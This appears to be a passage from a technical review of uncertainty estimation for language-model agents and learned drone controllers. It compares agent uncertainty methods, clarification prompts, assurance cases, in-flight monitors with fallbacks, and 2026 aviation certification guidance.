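Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT, it lowered forecasts equally for good and bad code, so it added no information. Rescaling the original forecasts gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the reviewer was asked to look for bugs. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad code, but these differences were not statistically significant.

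Using several models does not fix the overconfidence. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Models can agree because they share an error, as can networks in an ensemble. The models date from around the start of 2026. Newer models that solve more of these tasks would be less overconfident even if their forecasts stayed the same.

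### Combining uncertainty across steps

Researchers have also tried to score a whole run from the probabilities the model gives to its own words. SAUP, a method from 2025, weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation and combines the weighted values. Tracer, a 2026 successor, combines warning signs from across the run.

Other methods try to use the dependence between steps. UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from what it inherits from earlier ones. RUPA, which Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Sequence to Structure*, draws links between related steps and computes

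risk of a step = its own uncertainty + 0.7 × risk of linked steps + 0.3 × risk of recent steps

Both risks of earlier steps are weighted averages. A link to an action the agent is now repeating has a base strength of 0.95, while a link to the previous step has a base strength of 0.35. Links also weaken by a fifth for each step they go back.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on τ²-bench, on command-line tasks and on general research questions. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three benchmarks:

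| Model | Word uncertainty alone | SAUP | Tracer | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

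RUPA had the best average for every model, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.01 to 0.05. It came first in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. UProp, which also uses dependence, did no better overall than SAUP or Tracer. Results varied far more between models than between methods.

The best evidence that the links matter comes from a control experiment with MiniMax, in which replacing them with random links lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as low as removing them did (0.678). RUPA's scores were also useful during a run. When Qwen3.5-27B proposed several actions and a program picked the one with the lowest RUPA risk score, the success rate on command-line tasks was 21.3%, compared with 10.5% for random choice and 15.0% for choosing by SAUP.

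Ma and colleagues did not compare RUPA with the length of the run, which can be a strong competitor. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied GPT-5.1's stated confidences on household tasks and got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and a product of more numbers below 1 is smaller. (Matsnev's formula also takes a root that would largely cancel this effect, but the published calibration errors fit a plain product.)

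Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that combining uncertainty estimates across steps could hurt. On τ²-bench, with five models, the best of their SAUP-based methods averaged an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than guessing. Using only the probability of the last action gave 0.53. Their adaptations didn't use SAUP's trained weights, so these results don't directly test the original method.

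Two other approaches often did better. Asking the model to judge its finished run gave an average AUROC of 0.691 across all the data, and checking whether three more runs took similar actions gave 0.705. Both averages overstate performance because they use the best variant for each model and data set. Agreement between runs is also misleading when an agent is consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of phone-company tasks, and a score based on whether its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of 0.342.

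### Ambiguous requests

When a request is incomplete, an agent can carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong job. *Position* argues that uncertainty from incomplete requests needs its own category beside aleatoric and epistemic. The agent may not know which task the user has in mind, or it may lack a detail, such as the country in a question about a film's release date. A study cited in the paper found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches.

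As with the drone's hidden payload, this uncertainty looks aleatoric if the agent has only the conversation so far, and epistemic if it can ask the user a question. More training would not reduce it, because only the user has the missing information.

Suppose an agent does a job correctly 95% of the time when it understands the order, but the order has two possible readings, and the more likely one has a probability of 60%. If the agent acts on that reading, it satisfies the user 57% of the time. Perfect training would raise this only to 60%, while asking the user which reading they meant would raise it to 95%.

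The paper also acknowledges that the older terms remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which data to collect, and that a model with enough records of past conversations may learn when to ask without any special theory. Lin and colleagues still classify ambiguous requests as aleatoric uncertainty, but they also recommend asking a clarifying question. Under either classification, the practical question is whether an agent can detect an incomplete request.

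Matsnev tested this by changing the prompt. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing), and separately rates its confidence in the action. If the incompleteness rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a simulated online shop and in ALFWorld, and compared this prompt with one in which the agent gave a single confidence score that was kept in its memory.

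The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that the agent noticed. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Shop, single confidence | Shop, separate ratings | Household, single confidence | Household, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
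| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Separate ratings helped in nine of the ten comparisons, but the scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that asks every time scores 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete. The average score was about the same as that on household tasks and well below it in the shop. Accuracy is more informative, since asking every time scores only 50%. With separate ratings, agents averaged 68% accuracy on household tasks and 49% in the shop.

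Better questions also did not reliably improve results. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks with missing details fell from 56% to 23% with separate ratings, even though it received the full request whenever it asked about an incomplete one. Matsnev suggests that rating the request uses up reasoning that the task needs. Across all models and tests, the success rate was 27.0% with separate ratings and 27.8% with a single remembered confidence, a difference that could be chance.

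### What carries over to physical controllers

None of these experiments used a physical machine, and ALFWorld's rooms exist only as text. But the arithmetic of dependent steps applies to any controller. The legs of a drone's flight can be affected by the same wind, so multiplying their separate success rates can be as misleading as it is for an agent's steps.

The comparison with a clock also applies to drones. A drone that is still searching when most successful flights would have landed is probably in trouble, whatever its software reports. Engineers should check whether an in-flight alarm, such as the one for erratic steering, predicts failure better than elapsed time and remaining charge do. They should also check the alarm's forecasts separately for early and late parts of the flight.

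Request uncertainty matters wherever people give orders in words. "Survey the farm" is ambiguous whether a language model or a conventional planner receives it, and asking for clarification before take-off takes little time. The F1 scores depend on the prompts and on how Matsnev removed the details, so they don't indicate how often a drone's software would detect an ambiguous order.

The overconfidence measured in language-model agents doesn't transfer to a trained policy that makes no verbal forecasts. Forecasts from simulated flights can also be too optimistic, but the cause is errors in the simulator. The results on agents are more relevant if a language model plans the drone's missions or reviews its flight plans, since engineers might then treat the model's stated confidence as evidence.

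Repairs are likely to transfer worst. An agent can close a wrong file and open the right one, but a drone cannot recover the charge it spent on a wrong turn. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of stepping in:

benefit = expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the run continues

Two drones that each have a 30% chance of failing require different decisions if one is above a safe landing site and the other is over water.

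## Using the estimates in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a set standard in a stated use. Whether a 30% chance of failure is acceptable, for example, depends on the standard set for the mission. Engineers use estimates of trajectory uncertainty in an assurance case to set the conditions a controller may fly in, to decide whether to accept it, and to monitor it in flight.

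### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case starts from a claim about the whole system. Engineers break it into smaller claims until a test result or measurement directly supports each one. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, by Eilers, Burton and colleagues, presents this breakdown in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that also records context and assumptions. A defeater is anything that could undermine the argument. In one approach the paper describes, confidence in a case depends on how many of the possible defeaters engineers have ruled out.

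The main claim for the drone might be that, under policy A, it runs out of charge on at most 1% of long-route flights this season in winds of up to 8 metres per second.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The order means the long route and nothing farther (task) | Confirmation from the customer | The customer also wants the far field |
| The installed policy is A (planner) | A check of the software version | Someone has retrained the policy since the tests |
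| The wind model fits the route (environment) | Wind measurements | Nobody has measured behind the ridge |
| Given all this, at most 1% of flights run out of charge | Rollouts checked against real flights | Extreme gusts are more common than the model assumes |

In the method Imrie and colleagues propose, engineers build the assurance case during development instead of writing it afterwards. The six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data and test plans, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team fills in a template argument with the evidence collected so far, and returns to an earlier stage if the controller fails a requirement. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes another framework for such cases and demonstrates it on three small-drone applications.

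### Accepting policy A and rejecting policy B

On the long route, the mean reserve is 16 points for policy A and 8 for policy B, each with a standard deviation of 4 from the wind. A reserve below zero means that the flight needed more charge than the battery held. If the wind's effect follows a bell curve, zero lies four standard deviations below A's mean and two below B's:

policy A: chance of running out = 0.003%

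policy B: chance of running out = 2.3%

Policy A is well within the 1% limit and policy B is not. (Both failed the earlier standard of 20 points on 95% of flights, so a policy can be fit for one claim and unfit for another on the same route.)

Averaging the two gives 1.1%. That is the right forecast for a drone that is equally likely to be running policy A or B, but not for either policy alone. An assessor who relied on it would reject A along with B. Fitting a single bell curve to the pooled results, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 32, gives a worse estimate of 1.7%.

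A's figure of 0.003% depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. If engineers knew only the mean and the variance, the chance of running out could be as high as 5.9%, so they have to state the assumption in the case and defend it. The assumption also greatly reduces the testing needed. If 25 test flights average 16 points and the standard deviation really is 4, the engineers can be 95% confident that the mean is at least 14.7, which puts the chance of running out at about 0.01% or less. Without the assumption, they would need 299 flights without a failure to support the 1% limit.

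### Matching the remedy to the source

With a standard deviation of 4 points, a policy needs a mean reserve of at least 9.3 points to meet the limit. Policy B is 1.3 points short, and there are several ways to make up the difference:

| Source of the uncertainty | Remedy | What policy B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Retrain or replace it | A new version with a mean of at least 9.3 points, or policy A instead |
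| Task | Clarify or restrict the order | A route that uses 1.3 points less charge |
| Environment, not yet measured | Measure it | A wind survey behind the ridge |
| Environment, chance | Add margin or avoid bad weather | 1.3 points more charge, or flights only when the wind's standard deviation is at most 3.4 points |

The wind survey could change the decision about policy B but not about policy A. In the earlier example, mild wind raised policy A's mean by 3 points and strong wind lowered it by 3 points. If wind has the same effect on policy B, B would run out on 0.3% of flights in mild wind and 10.6% in strong wind, so the survey would show whether B is acceptable. Policy A would run out on fewer than 0.1% of flights in either case.

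Engineers who mistake the source of the uncertainty can leave the danger in place. Suppose they see the pooled figure of 1.1%, blame the wind and add margin. An extra 0.2 points of charge is enough to bring the average down to 1%, but drones with policy B would still run out on 2% of flights. The problem is the planner, so the remedy is to stop installing B.

The opposite mistake is to treat chance as a lack of knowledge that more testing could fix. Another 1,000 test flights would give the engineers a more precise estimate of policy B's failure rate, but would not lower it from 2.3%. The wrong repair can also do harm, as it did in the robot-arm test with the heavier cube.

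The source of the variation doesn't always determine the best remedy. For example, a gust is part of the environment, but if a drone hits a tree in a gust because it was never trained in wind, engineers can retrain it.

### Hazard analysis and qualification

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) worked through such a case in *RL-STPA*. They adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. Analysts normally examine each control action separately, but a neural network has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases and tested the trained policy on each.

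One example is a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The analysis starts with the losses to prevent, such as injury or a damaged drone, and then lists the hazards that could cause them, such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. For the obstacle-avoidance phase, it identifies four unsafe actions: not avoiding an obstacle, swerving when there is none, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. Simulations with varied wind and obstacles then tested which of these occurred, using 20 runs per condition.

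| Wind speed | Successful runs past one tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training.

The data don't strongly support that limit. With one failure in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in the baseline runs. Keeping that distance was one of the system's safety constraints, but all the baseline runs counted as successes. An assessor should therefore check each constraint separately from mission success.

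Senczyszyn and colleagues also used the analysis to change the training, adding stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper gives no results for the retrained policy, but *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues from September 2025, reports that training with wind raised success from 55% to 95%. If each figure comes from 20 runs, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The slides call this condition "heavy wind", but the paper gives the 55% result for medium wind of 9 metres per second.

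The slides place the hazard analysis within a seven-step qualification process:

1. Set the requirements.
2. Choose the algorithm and build the simulator.
3. Write the reward and cost functions and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the trained policies and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Engineers repeat the process for every candidate algorithm and add requirements based on experience in use. Comparing trained policies before qualifying one would reveal the difference between A and B. The process doesn't guarantee that engineers find every hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that the simulator may leave out real causes of failure.

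### Monitoring in flight, with a fallback

A monitor tracks a warning signal during the mission and hands control to a fallback when the signal crosses a threshold. The fallback is usually simpler than the learned policy and easier to verify. A warehouse vehicle might stop and call for help, while a drone might land at the nearest safe site.

With a monitor, the claim about the drone has two parts:

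chance of loss = chance of a failure without an alarm + chance of an alarm × chance that the fallback then fails

Suppose policy B flies the long route, and the wind's variance of 16 arises equally before and after the ridge. At the ridge, the monitor forecasts the reserve at landing from the charge used so far. If the forecast is below a threshold, the fallback lands the drone nearby.

| Land early if the forecast is below | Early landings | Needless early landings | Flights that still run out of charge |
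|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 2 points | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 points | 7.9% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 6 points | 24.0% | 21.9% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 4 points would bring policy B within the 1% limit, although most of the early landings would be needless. Raising it to 6 points would cause about 26 more early landings for each drone saved. That is worthwhile only if losing a drone costs at least 26 times as much as landing early.

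These figures assume that the fallback always works. With a threshold of 4 points, the total stays within the 1% limit only if the fallback fails on at most 2.2% of early landings. If it fails on 5% of them, none of these thresholds meets the limit, and 6 points is worse than 4 because the drone uses the fallback more often.

Eilers and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated 10 by 10 grid. Their monitor is an ensemble of agents that treats disagreement about the next action as a warning. Agents can also disagree when two routes are equally good, so an improved version subtracts the disagreement that would occur if the unfamiliar obstacle were a familiar one.

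| | No monitor | Simple disagreement | Corrected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 4.2% | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| False alarms | none | 11.5% | 11.2% |

The monitors removed most of the hazards, and the correction removed about a third of those that remained. But these results assume that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. The corrected version also has to identify the unfamiliar object before it can replace it, and identifying it may be the hardest part of the problem. Every test included an unfamiliar obstacle, so a larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary use, as with the alarm for erratic steering.

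### The shared blind spot

A system's estimate of its own uncertainty has the same blind spots as the system, which is a serious objection to using it in an assurance case. If the training data contained no fog, the controller may fly badly in fog, which is when engineers most need a reliable estimate, but the estimate may also be wrong there.

For example, if the battery gauge always reads five points high, the monitor's forecast of the charge at the ridge is also five points too high. The monitor then lands the drone early on less than 0.1% of flights, instead of 7.9%. The drone runs out of charge on 2.2% of flights, almost as often as with no monitor. An assessor who finds very few alarms in the records could mistake this for evidence of safety.

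Some experimental evidence also supports the objection. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (February 2023), Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues proposed using uncertainty estimates in the assurance case for a learned controller. They trained a simulated warehouse vehicle to avoid blue and dark red obstacles. A separate autoencoder, trained on camera images of these obstacles, flagged improbable images as unfamiliar.

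Schmoeller Roza and colleagues then ran the vehicle about 70 times among green obstacles of other shapes. Uncertainty was high in some crashes and in very few runs without a crash, but other crashes raised no alarm. They suggest that the detector may have missed the obstacle, the policy may have lacked training, or the vehicle may have hit a wall. They measured uncertainty only at the end of each run, so the test doesn't show whether an alarm would have come in time to prevent a crash.

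They present these results as preliminary and say that, for an assurance case, engineers would still have to define the operating conditions precisely, test far more widely, decide what the vehicle does after an alarm and cover the remaining risks by other methods. Engineers would also have to relate the uncertainty to a failure rate. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues suggest treating the uncertainty as an upper limit. If a scene has a 30% chance of being unfamiliar, the risk of a failure caused by unfamiliarity should be below 30%. This limit is valid only if the 30% is calibrated, and it is too loose to support a claimed failure rate of 1%.

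One reply to the objection is to have an independent team look for the blind spots. In the method of Imrie and colleagues, this team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. In their example, the arrival rate met the 60% requirement both in 500 random trials (60.8%) and in a formal model built from 5,000 trials (60.4%). Only the independent team's trials near obstacles revealed the weakness. This works only if the testers think of conditions that the developers overlooked.

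Eilers and colleagues reply that an observer outside the learned controller can detect what the controller doesn't represent. But their own monitor is only partly independent, because it compares agents that all trained on the same kinds of obstacle. A separate charge sensor would check the drone's battery gauge better than a second program that reads the same gauge.

A third reply is that engineers can test a monitor like any other instrument, by counting missed hazards and false alarms, without assuming that its uncertainty estimate is correct. This answers the objection only for the conditions they test. If they measure a low miss rate with green obstacles, they still know little about how often the monitor will miss glass ones.

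The objection is therefore stronger against using the estimate to approve a mission than against using it to stop one. A false alarm makes the drone land early, which is less serious than losing the drone because the estimate was wrongly low. Engineers can cancel a flight when the estimated uncertainty is high, but require independent evidence before treating low uncertainty as a reason to launch.

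### Aviation guidance at the end of 2026

In September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) presented its approach to other aviation authorities, advising them to ask applicants what the system is for, where its operating limits lie and what it should not be used for. Applicants should have validation evidence for normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, linked to the safety assessment. They also need a realistic role for the human operator and a way to detect declining performance after deployment.

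EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. It says an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification if someone independently checks all its output, but needs qualification if people rely on unchecked output for safety. This principle bears on the blind-spot objection.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the technical objectives in EASA's earlier guidance. Applicants have to test a model on independent data that reflect operating conditions and put numerical limits on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. If the onboard hardware or software changes, they must reassess which evidence still holds. The guidance concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and did not fully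 address reinforcement learning.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The public could comment until 12 August. The paper is guidance, not a binding rule. EASA published its proposed rules separately in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments on these rules.

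SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft under which developers must set system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. Developers must meet more objectives when a failure would have more serious effects. The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and excludes functions at the two most critical assurance levels. The committee left reinforcement learning for the second issue.

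In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. It also listed a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of 30 June 2027. The first issue would therefore not cover the drone's policy, even if the policy never learned after installation, because it learned from rewards instead of examples with known answers.

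Regulators can approve individual systems before the standards are ready. EASA can set special conditions for an application, and the US Federal Aviation Administration agrees on suitable evidence case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its makers deliberately chose a function with low safety risk, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.
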